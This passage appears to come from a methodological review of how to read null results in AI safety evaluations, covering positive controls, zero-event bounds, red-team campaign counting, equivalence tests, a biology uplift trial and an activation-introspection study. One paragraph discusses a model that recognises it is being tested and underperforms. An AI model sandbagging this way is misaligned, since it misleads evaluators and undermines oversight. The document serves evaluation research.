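The upper limit of 5.8% for a score of 0 out of 50 still holds, but the control's success rate of 2% is also below that limit, so the bound does not distinguish the tested model from one that can do the task. The evaluator should report both the model's score and the control's rate, for example, "The model failed all 50 attempts at a task on which a capable model succeeds about once in 50." It would be better still to run more attempts, or to improve the set-up until the control succeeds more often.

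The evaluator also needs a good estimate of the control's rate. If the 2% comes from one success in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 10.6%, and the chance that an equally capable model fails all 50 attempts could be anywhere from less than 1% to 98%. Ten successes in 500 would narrow the range for that chance to between 16% and 62%. When successes are rare, the control therefore needs more attempts than the tested model. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never report how often the test succeeds on them, and without that rate a reader cannot judge how strong the null result is.

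In red-teaming, an attack campaign's success rate on models that lack the property also matters. Kaur gives an invented example of a campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If the campaign instead succeeded on 85% of acceptable models, failure would be only 1.5 times as probable. It would then be very weak evidence of safety, even though the campaign would do just as well on its positive control.

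### Floor effects

A positive control can pass overall even if most of the tasks are too hard for it. If it solves 4 of 40 tasks and never solves the others, only those 4 have been shown to detect the ability, and a null on the other 36 is not evidence that the ability is absent. This is a floor effect, in which scores cluster at or near zero and don't show differences in ability. It affects comparisons most. For example, if a model scores zero on hacking tasks before and after fine-tuning, the team can't tell whether fine-tuning made it better at hacking.

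A floor appears in the logs as long runs in which strong and weak models alike make progress and then hit a limit. Kirgis and colleagues describe an example from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Some agents wrote unit tests for their own solutions, which was associated with better intermediate results but made no visible difference to final scores, because hardly any agent solved a whole task.

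Evaluators can fix this by adding easier tasks, giving credit for intermediate steps or raising the limits on time and computation. If they cannot do any of these, they can restrict the claim to tasks that the control solves, provided they choose those tasks using the control's results and not the tested model's. The International Network also recommends a baseline such as human performance, without which a reader cannot tell whether 10% is a good score or a poor one.

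### Reporting an instrument failure

If a test fails one of these checks and the evaluator cannot repair it, the evaluator can report only that the test gives no evidence about the model, and should name the fault if it is known. For example, the evaluator could write, "A capable reference model also scored 0 of 50, so this test could not have detected the ability and gives no evidence about the tested model." The sentence "We found no evidence that the model can break into servers" would be true even if the server had been switched off during the test, but most readers will take it as reassurance.

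When only some attempts fail for technical reasons, the evaluator can exclude them if the fault was unrelated to what the model was doing. For example, if a network outage hits 12 of 50 attempts at random, the other 38 are still usable. But timeouts may occur in the attempts where the model was trying something ambitious, so excluding them could remove the attempts most likely to succeed.

Evaluators have several reasons to report broken runs instead of discarding them. People look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. A developer who wants a high coding score will look for grading errors that lower it, but has less reason to look for errors that lower a score for bioweapons knowledge. A list of every rejected run, with its score and the reason for rejecting it, lets readers see whether the repairs all moved scores in the same direction. It also shows how many times the team ran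 the test before accepting a result. The International Network asks evaluators to document the faults they find, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final run.

Reporting a broken test also helps other evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their analysis of τ-Bench that another team had already found many of the same faults, and they call for a public register of known problems in each benchmark. In a safety report, omitting a broken test also hides from readers that the ability it was meant to measure remains untested.

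## Putting an upper limit on a rate after zero or few successes

If a test works, a run without successes limits how often the model can succeed. Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It then fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which such a run would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

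*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 attempts, this is the 5.8% quoted earlier for the practice server. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is always slightly below 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. For 50 attempts, the approximation gives 6%. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) presents the same arithmetic as a hypothesis test, in which after *n* failures (1 − ε)ⁿ is the exact p-value for the hypothesis that the rate is at least ε.

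Srivastava gives the number of trials without a success needed for three common limits, which is 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many trials. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public set, the limit is 0.57%. The limit is not an estimate of the rate, because a model that could never break into the practice server would also score 0 of 50 and have a limit of 5.8%.

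### One success, or a few

When the count is not zero, the usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count no higher than the observed one would occur 5% of the time. Statistical software computes it, but for low rates you can approximate it by replacing the 3 in 3/*n* with 4.7 for one success, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

A report should state whether its limit is one-sided. A two-sided interval usually splits the 5% error probability between its lower and upper ends, which raises the upper end. For 0 of 50, the one-sided limit is 5.8% and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 7.1%. For 1 of 50, they are 9.1% and 10.6%. A limit on how often something bad happens only needs to be one-sided. But a reader who compares one laboratory's one-sided limit with another's two-sided limit will see a difference even if both laboratories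 got the same result.

A team that wants a limit of 1% but expects an occasional success can plan 473 trials and allow one success, or plan 628 and allow two. It has to choose before running any trials. If it plans 299 trials, sees one success and then extends the run to 473, its chance of passing a model with a true rate of 1% rises from 5% to 7.6%, because the model gets two chances to pass.

Limits also help with ratios of small counts. Srivastava gives an invented example in which a failure leads to harm in 12 of 40 trials without a safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. The raw rates are 30% and 1.25%, which suggests that the safeguard prevents 96% of the harm. Dividing the upper limit on the rate with the safeguard by the lower limit on the rate without it gives 0.41, so the cautious claim is that the safeguard prevents at least 59% of the harm.

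### A grader that misses successes

The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every success. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the recorded success rate is *s* × *p*, where *p* is the true rate, so the upper limit on *p* is the usual limit divided by *s*. With a grader that catches 60% of successes, the upper limit after 0 successes in 50 attempts rises from 5.8% to 9.7%.

To estimate *s*, the evaluator can plant known successes among the outputs and count how many the grader marks. This estimate is also uncertain. If the grader catches 12 of 20, the true share it catches could be as low as 39% at 95% confidence, which raises the limit for 0 of 50 to about 15%. Since either of the two limits may be wrong, the combined claim has a confidence of only 90%. Planting more successes is often the cheapest way to improve the bound, because grading an extra transcript costs less than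 running an extra attempt. The planted successes should include some achieved by unusual methods, which a grader is most likely to miss.

A grader that sometimes marks failures as successes does not affect the limit when the count is zero. When the count is small, someone can read the transcripts marked as successes and remove the false ones.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Benchmark authors often write several prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Twenty-five versions of one request therefore carry less information than 25 separate requests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are independent, and at ρ = 1 all versions of a request have the same outcome. Dividing the number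 of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that with *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, and a model gives no harmful answers. If the prompts were independent, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 0.6%. With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 147 and the limit is about 2%. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size this way is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance and the zero-event formula is for a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate. It gives a limit of about 1.2% for this example, so the rough method is too cautious here, though setting the limit too low by ignoring the families would be a worse mistake. At the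 extreme of ρ = 1, the benchmark has only 20 independent trials and the limit is 14%.

An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because identical outcomes show no pattern within families. The evaluator must take ρ from another run, such as the positive control's, or assume a high value. Statistical models can estimate such structure when results vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how explicit models can separate the sources of variance in benchmark results and estimate each item's difficulty.

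### What counts as one trial

A laboratory that samples several responses to each prompt can use either the number of prompts or the number of responses as the denominator, and the two rates measure different things. Kaur analyses a historical example, the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four of them drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. With prompts as the denominator, the rate is 4 of 328, and the two-sided 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%.

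But the model answered each prompt five times, which makes 1,640 responses. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, about half the responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, so responses to the same prompt were correlated, and 4 of 1,640 would have been the wrong count to put into the formula.

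Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* claims that the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-teaming evaluation. A reader cannot judge this claim without the counts. If Claude 2 had given 4 harmful responses and Claude 1.3 had given 8 on equal numbers of prompts, two equally safe models would produce a split at least that favourable to the new model 19% of the time. Comparing two models takes far more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a laboratory needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

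In expert red-teaming, a whole campaign usually counts as one trial. An attacker who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A second trial means starting again with another operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Five failed campaigns of 100 prompts each therefore put an upper limit of 45% on the success rate of such a campaign. Treating them as 500 trials would give a limit of 0.6%. Kaur calls counting prompts as trials the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the method in their own favour.

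If an agent makes ten attempts at each of a benchmark's 40 tasks, the 400 attempts provide a good deal of evidence about those tasks, but the effective sample size for a claim about similar tasks in general is much closer to 40.

### When a null is evidence of absence

An upper limit leaves open whether the result should make anyone more confident that the property is absent. The likelihood ratio answers that. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one trial detects the property when it is present, and *q*₀ the probability that one trial reports a detection when it is absent. A single trial gives a null with probability 1 − *q*₁ in the first case and 1 − *q*₀ in the second. For *n* independent nulls, the likelihood ratio is therefore

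[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

A null result is evidence of absence whenever *q*₁ is larger than *q*₀. The strength of that evidence depends on the gap between the two rates and the number of trials. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" applies when the two rates are nearly equal.

The red-team campaign described earlier succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so one failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the odds that the model was unsafe were even beforehand, they are now 1 to 9, and the probability has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark that distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. If the campaign's success rates were 90% and 85% instead, it would take six failures in a row to provide at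 least that much evidence.

The prior probability that the model is unsafe still matters. If other evidence had put it at 80%, the same failed campaign would lower it to 31%. The null would be good evidence of safety but would still leave a substantial chance that the model is unsafe.

Evaluators can measure *q*₁ on a positive control. To measure *q*₀, they need models known to be acceptable, which Kaur considers harder to obtain. When *q*₀ is uncertain, the cautious choice is a high value, which makes the null weaker evidence. In many capability tests, a model without the ability can succeed only through a grading error, so *q*₀ is close to zero and the ratio reduces to (1 − *q*₁)ⁿ, the expression behind the zero-event limit. The 5.8% is therefore also the success rate at which fifty failures are 20 times less probable than at a rate of zero.

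With a strong control, the formula soon produces implausibly small figures. If the known-capable model breaks into the server in 90% of its attempts, an equally capable model would fail 50 times in a row with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰. That number is not credible, because a single cause could make every attempt fail. Suppose that, if the tested model has the ability, there is a 5% chance that the test cannot bring it out, perhaps because the model recognises the test and underperforms. Then the probability of a null when the ability is present is at least 5%, and no number of attempts can push the likelihood ratio below 1/20. Kaur makes this point using information theory, arguing that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the trials together can reveal. Once the formula's ratio is well below the chance of a shared failure,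 the evaluator gains more by varying the prompts, tools and fine-tuning than by adding attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart deny that failed evaluations set an upper bound on a capability, but they accept statistical predictions about tasks from the same set. For example, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from that set. The limits in this section are predictions of this kind, so they are consistent with that view. Applying them to real use requires a further assumption about how the test inputs compare with those the model will receive.

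### Kaur's ladder

Kaur applies these formulas to a series of increasingly strong claims. Each column below is for a harm rate that would make a model unsafe, and a "safe" model has half that rate. Each cell gives the number of clean, independent trials the claim requires.

| Claim | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some stated limit (95% confidence) | any number | any number | any number | any number |
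| The odds shift 2-fold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift 10-fold towards safety | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift 100-fold towards safety | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public benchmarks that Kaur reviews has 2,100 items. A run of that size with zero successes supports every claim in the 1% column, the first two claims in the 0.1% column, and only an upper limit at the lower rates.

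The third row is easy to misread because it comes from the zero-event formula and involves no comparison with a safe model. After 299 clean trials, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but the probability that the model is unsafe is not necessarily 5%. For example, if the rate must be either 1% or 0.5%, and both were equally likely before testing, the probability that it is 1% is still 18% after those trials.

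The other rows depend heavily on the choice of one half. At a harm rate of 1%, a tenfold shift takes 458 clean trials if the alternative is 0.5%, about 255 if it is 0.1%, and 230 if it is zero. Kaur chose one half because safety reports claim that reduction most often, and it suits comparing two versions of a chatbot that both misbehave occasionally. For a capability that a model either has or lacks, a rate near zero is the more natural alternative, and the ladder then sets the number of trials about twice as high as necessary. An evaluator who uses the ladder should replace one half with the ratio that fits the claim.

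Clustering reduces the effective sample size. Counted as independent, AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1%. If they came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 153, enough only for the twofold shift. Even with the larger allowance from a beta-binomial model, AdvBench would still fall short of the 5% standard in the third row.

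#### The boundary

For sufficiently rare harms, the required number of trials exceeds anything a laboratory could run. Let *N* be the largest feasible number of trials, τ the likelihood ratio that the decision requires, and *r* the safe rate divided by the unsafe one. Kaur proves that no clean run can provide the required evidence if the harm rate is below about

−ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

If at most 100,000 trials are feasible and *r* = 0.5, they cannot produce a twofold shift for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, or a hundredfold shift for rates below about 9 in 100,000. Taking zero as the alternative halves both thresholds but doesn't remove them. The maximum of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and a laboratory that could run ten times as many could produce the same shifts at rates ten times lower.

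Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, since nobody has good measurements of how often models provide such help. The proof also covers only independent trials under a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule may make the rate testable, but the limit then applies to borderline answers as well as dangerous ones. More discriminating campaigns also help because each trial yields more evidence. Kaur says the result would be overturned if someone showed that adaptive testing of rare harms needs fewer trials than the formula's inverse relation to the harm rate implies.

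#### A clean run against one failure

Kaur finds that for common harms, a run with no harmful answers is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The likelihood ratios for 520 trials show why.

| Rates compared | No harmful outputs in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.2 to 1 for the higher rate |
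| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

The finding is correct but less surprising than it sounds. In the first row, a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than a clean run. One failure is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run only when the rate is below about 0.13%. The two outcomes support different rates, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only between those two figures, and there both are weak evidence.

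The comparison is also only about the rate. One confirmed harmful output proves that the model can produce it, and for a severe harm that may be enough to stop a deployment whatever the rate. Kaur treats that question separately, and the crossing point is not a reason to discount a confirmed failure.

### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate, counts the successes in *n* independent trials, and asks whether the count is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. The paper derives exact tests and extends them to cases where the evaluator wants to stop early or tests several capabilities at once.

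For early stopping they use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator names a rate *p*₀ that is too high and a lower rate *p*₁, and keeps a running total. In the notation of *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, the total after *n* trials with *S* successes is

*L* = *S* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *S*) ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]

*L* is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and it rises slightly with each trial without a success and falls sharply with each success. The evaluator keeps testing until *L* reaches one of two boundaries. If *L* rises to ln[(1 − β)/α], the evaluator accepts the lower rate, *p*₁, and if it falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], the evaluator accepts the higher rate, *p*₀. The tolerated chance of passing a model whose rate is *p*₀ is α, and the tolerated chance of failing one whose rate is *p*₁ is β.

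Consider a sequential probability ratio test that compares success rates of 1% and 0.1%, with α = 5% and β = 20%. Each clean trial (one without a success) adds about 0.009 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each success subtracts 2.3, which cancels about 254 clean trials. The model passes after 307 clean trials with no successes. It fails immediately if a success occurs in the first 83 trials, while a later first success extends the test.

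Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on the fixed plan it replaces. A model with a 1% success rate has more than a 5% chance of producing no successes in fewer than 299 trials, so no procedure can certify an upper limit of 1% at 95% confidence with fewer than 299 trials, even if none succeeds. A sequential test can save about a third of the trials in a fixed plan of 473 that allows one success. If the model never succeeds, the test saves nothing over a fixed plan of 299 that allows no successes, though it may still end sooner on a model whose rate is above the limit.

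*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of assisted and automated driving, requires both rates to be stricter than the acceptable limit. Otherwise, an evaluator with a limit of 1% might set the rates at 0.5% and 1.5%, and a model with a rate of 1.2% would pass more often than α allows, despite being over the limit.

Testing more capabilities raises the chance of false reassurance about at least one. If a laboratory tests ten capabilities at the 5% level and the model's true rate is 1% on all of them, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and a limit of 1%, each then needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that support healthcare decisions, uses a less demanding version called Holm-Bonferroni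 for its eight pass-or-fail criteria. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/8, the next with 5%/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. If a criterion's confidence interval includes its threshold, the verdict is "inconclusive".

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes test, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/*m*, the second smallest with twice that, and so on up to 5% for the largest of the *m*. In its basic form, the Simes test can show only that at least one of the capabilities is below its threshold, which is rarely what a safety report needs.

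The laboratory needs a correction if it will list whichever capabilities passed and call each of them absent, but not if it will claim only that all ten rates are below 1%, and only when all ten tests pass. It would make that claim falsely only if a capability with a rate of 1% or more passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that a model whose rates are all below 1% has ten chances to fail by bad luck.

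Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply their tests to published data and find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. Their abstract does not name the evaluations. A laboratory could also dispute a threshold that others infer from its policy, which is another reason to state one before testing. The finding is plausible because many agent benchmarks are small. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a benchmark, the upper limit on its success rate is 7.2%, even if the tasks are independent and the grader is perfect. If the accompanying policy treats a success rate of 1% as dangerous, no result on those 40 tasks could have supported a claim of absence.

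## Showing that an effect is small

Many evaluations compare two conditions instead of estimating one rate. A developer may want to show that compressing a model left its refusals intact, or that access to a model gives attackers no real help. The usual tool is a significance test, which checks whether a difference as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the true difference were zero. If it would not be unlikely, the paper reports "no significant difference", and many readers take this to mean that the two conditions are alike.

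Suppose a developer compresses a model by rounding its weights, then sends 200 harmful requests to each version. The original refuses 180 and the compressed version refuses 176. The refusal rate fell by 2 percentage points, which is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a compressed model that answers nearly twice as many harmful requests as the original.

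A smaller test is less likely to find a difference, so a developer who hopes for a null result benefits from collecting less data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists underpowered designs among the threats to a trial's conclusions, and recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals rather than labeling results "significant" or "not significant". It also sets the significance threshold for novel causal claims at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false discoveries but misses more real effects, so a non-significant result under it is even weaker evidence that there is no effect.

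### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the difference is large enough to matter unless the data provide enough evidence that it is smaller.

1. Before the run, choose a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is at least δ in one direction.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is at least δ in the other direction.
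4. Claim that the difference is smaller than δ only if both tests reject.

The p-value for the whole claim is the larger of the two tests' p-values. At the 5% level, both tests reject when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ, so a reader can often run them from a published interval.

With a margin of 5 points, the compressed model fails the equivalence test. The p-value is 0.01 against a rise of 5 points in the refusal rate, but 0.17 against a fall of 5 points. The developer can't conclude that the versions differ or that they are alike. If the developer had sent 2,000 requests to each version and found the same two rates, the 90% interval would run from a fall of 3.6 points to a fall of 0.4 points, and the versions would pass. An ordinary significance test on the same data would also find a difference (p = 0.04). The two results would be consistent, because the compressed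 version would refuse slightly less often, by less than 5 points.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If both versions truly refuse 90% of requests, the developer needs about 620 requests per version for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 2,470. With 200 requests per version, the developer would have passed only if the two counts had been identical.

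The margin should be based on the harm a difference would do, and how large a difference looks depends on the scale. A fall in refusals from 90% to 85% is only five percentage points, but it means 50% more harmful answers. When only one direction matters, as is probably the case here, one of the two tests is enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

### Language models and laboratory novices

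Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial whose main result was not statistically significant. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could search the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease.

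Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues give this interval in an appendix, and recalculating it from the counts confirms it. The 90% interval, which an equivalence test at the 5% level needs, runs from −8.3 to 5.4. The result therefore shows equivalence within 9 points but not within 5. Only about 6% of participants completed the tasks, so a 9-point margin is too wide to be of much use.

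The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish, a difference of 21.6 points. The interval clearly excludes a gain that large. But those expected rates also imply that language models would multiply the completion rate by 2.15, and the trial does not exclude that, because the observed ratio of 0.79 has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Both groups did far worse than expected, which left little room for a large difference in percentage points and made the ratio very uncertain.

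| Claim about novices like these, over eight weeks | Does the main result support it? |
|---|---|
| Language models made no difference to completion | No |
| Language models raised completion by less than 7 percentage points, if at all | Yes |
| Language models did not raise completion by the planned 21.6 points | Yes |
| Language models did not double the completion rate | No |

The abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The trial supports this if "substantially" means by 7 percentage points or more, but not if it means a doubling. A biosecurity analyst might care more about the ratio, because doubling the number of people who can build a virus is serious even from a low base. Hong and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion, that access "did not improve completion", though they add that the low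 completion rates make the result less informative. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the true rate were 6% in both groups, a trial would need about 775 people per group, ten times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below 3 points.

Dropouts raise another problem for claims of equivalence. The main analysis counts the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. This makes the groups look more alike, because people who hardly used the models dilute any effect. That is cautious in a trial designed to find a benefit, but it favors a claim that the effect is small. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the upper limit rises from 6.9 to 8.2 points. Use of AI by the internet group would also bias the result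 toward a small effect. Four of its members admitted to occasional use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

#### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks, which pools information across tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model and its prior assumptions are right.) The probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

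This supports the claim that a gain of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely. It doesn't show that there was no uplift, and even a doubling remains possible. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. However, three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The 95% interval for the difference in success extends to 28 points, so the trial doesn't show that the effect on that task is small. Across the four main tasks, a larger share of the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. None of the p-values for task success would pass the 0.005 threshold, but "the models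 may have helped somewhat, and the trial was too small to measure how much" is still a better summary of these results than "the models didn't help".

### Can models report changes to their own activations?

Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* has far more data and claims a far tighter bound. Earlier experiments had found that some models can sometimes detect when a researcher changes their activations. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models while they worked on benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. In the main tests, Ferrara altered activations at layer 16 and asked about the change before the model had answered the benchmark question.

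Each altered run had a matching sham on the same benchmark item. Ferrara added two further comparisons:

- A random perturbation, designed to disturb the model's output as much as the real alteration did. A model that reports both equally often has noticed only that something disturbed it.
- A text-only observer, a separate copy of the model that sees only the visible text. A model that does no better than the observer may simply be inferring the change from the text.

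These comparisons protect against false positives. The matching was uneven across models, but this matters little for the null because no model beat the shams. Only Qwen2.5-7B received a closely matched perturbation. For Mistral-7B, the random perturbation disturbed the output about 40% more than the real alteration did, and the other six models received one matched only in size.

#### The two scores

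Ferrara measures detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For yes-or-no answers, it reduces to

AUROC = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)/2

where *H* is the share of altered runs in which the model says "yes" and *F* is the share of shams in which it does.

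The other score, d′ ("d-prime"), converts *H* and *F* to positions on a standard normal curve and subtracts *F*'s position from *H*'s. It is zero when the two shares are equal. Because a share of exactly 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite, Ferrara replaces 0 with 1/(2*n*) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of trials.

#### Results

Ferrara ran three sets of trials. The counts below are of complete pairs, in which the scorer could read an answer from both the altered run and its sham.

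| Trials | Models | Site of the alteration | Complete pairs | d′ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 2 | Layer 16 | 11,216 | 0.0039 (0.0017 to 0.0062) |
| Breadth | 3 | Six depths, three kinds of component | 1,113 | 0.022 (0.000 to 0.046) |
| Eight-model | 8 | Layer 16 | 508 | 0.000 (−0.041 to 0.043) |

The pooled AUROC of the dose trials is 0.5007, so the models said "yes" about 16 more times in the 11,216 altered runs than in the 11,216 shams. The interval for d′ excludes zero, so the difference would pass a significance test. Ferrara rightly doesn't report a detection, because with this many trials a difference far too small to use can still be significant.

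The equivalence test bounds the advantage at 0.15 percentage points of AUROC above chance. At that limit, someone who used the model's answers to judge 10,000 runs, half of them altered, would get about 15 more right than by tossing a coin, which is too weak a signal for any monitoring scheme to use.

Ferrara did not choose a margin in advance. The paper instead reports the smallest margin at which both tests would reject. This is the distance from 0.5 to the far confidence limit, so the margin is the same as the upper confidence limit. The limit is 0.15 at about 99.99% confidence and 0.11 at 95%. Ferrara argues that this method avoids an arbitrary threshold, but every data set yields such a margin, including the laboratory trial, where it is 8.3 percentage points. Someone still has to decide whether the margin is small enough, which is easy for 0.15 points and much harder for 8.3.

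#### Could the test have detected a report?

As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations and tested it on 100 new ones. The copy answered "yes" in all 100 altered runs and "no" in all 100 sham runs. Its d′ was 5.15, the value that the correction for extreme shares gives any perfect score on 100 trials of each kind. The result shows that the scoring works for a model that reports perfectly. It is weaker evidence about fainter signals, and Ferrara trained and tested the copy on only one kind of alteration.

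The other check was a linear probe on the activations. It classified 95.8% of held-out cases correctly for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Each figure comes from 48 cases, so the true accuracy for Mistral could be from about 60% to 86%. None of 200 probes trained on shuffled labels did as well in either model. A simple classifier could therefore detect the alteration from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model itself could use that information.

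Ferrara ran the probe on only two models and built the positive control from one of them. For the other six models, there is no evidence that the alteration left a readable trace or that the models could have reported it. Under Ferrara's own claim rules, a null is uninformative if either check fails. A null from these six is uninformative too, because Ferrara ran neither check on them.

#### From two models to eight

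The abstract says that none of the eight models answered better than chance, then gives the bound of 0.15 points without saying that it comes from only two of those models. The 11,216 pairs also come from only 384 benchmark items. Having many pairs narrows the interval for those two models, but the sample size is still two for a claim about open-weight models in general.

The eight-model trials are much less precise. Phi-4, for example, has 88 complete pairs and output "yes" in about 30% of altered runs. If the runs were independent, the 90% interval for its AUROC would extend about 6 percentage points on each side of the estimate, nearly 40 times the quoted bound. Two other models have only 10 and 12 complete pairs because most of their answers were unreadable.

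The breadth trials extend the null, but not the bound, to other layers and other parts of the network. Their pooled AUROC is 0.5036, which is 0.36 points above chance and so exceeds the 0.15-point bound. The effect is still very small, and the interval for d′ reaches zero. A careful summary would give these trials a separate, looser bound.

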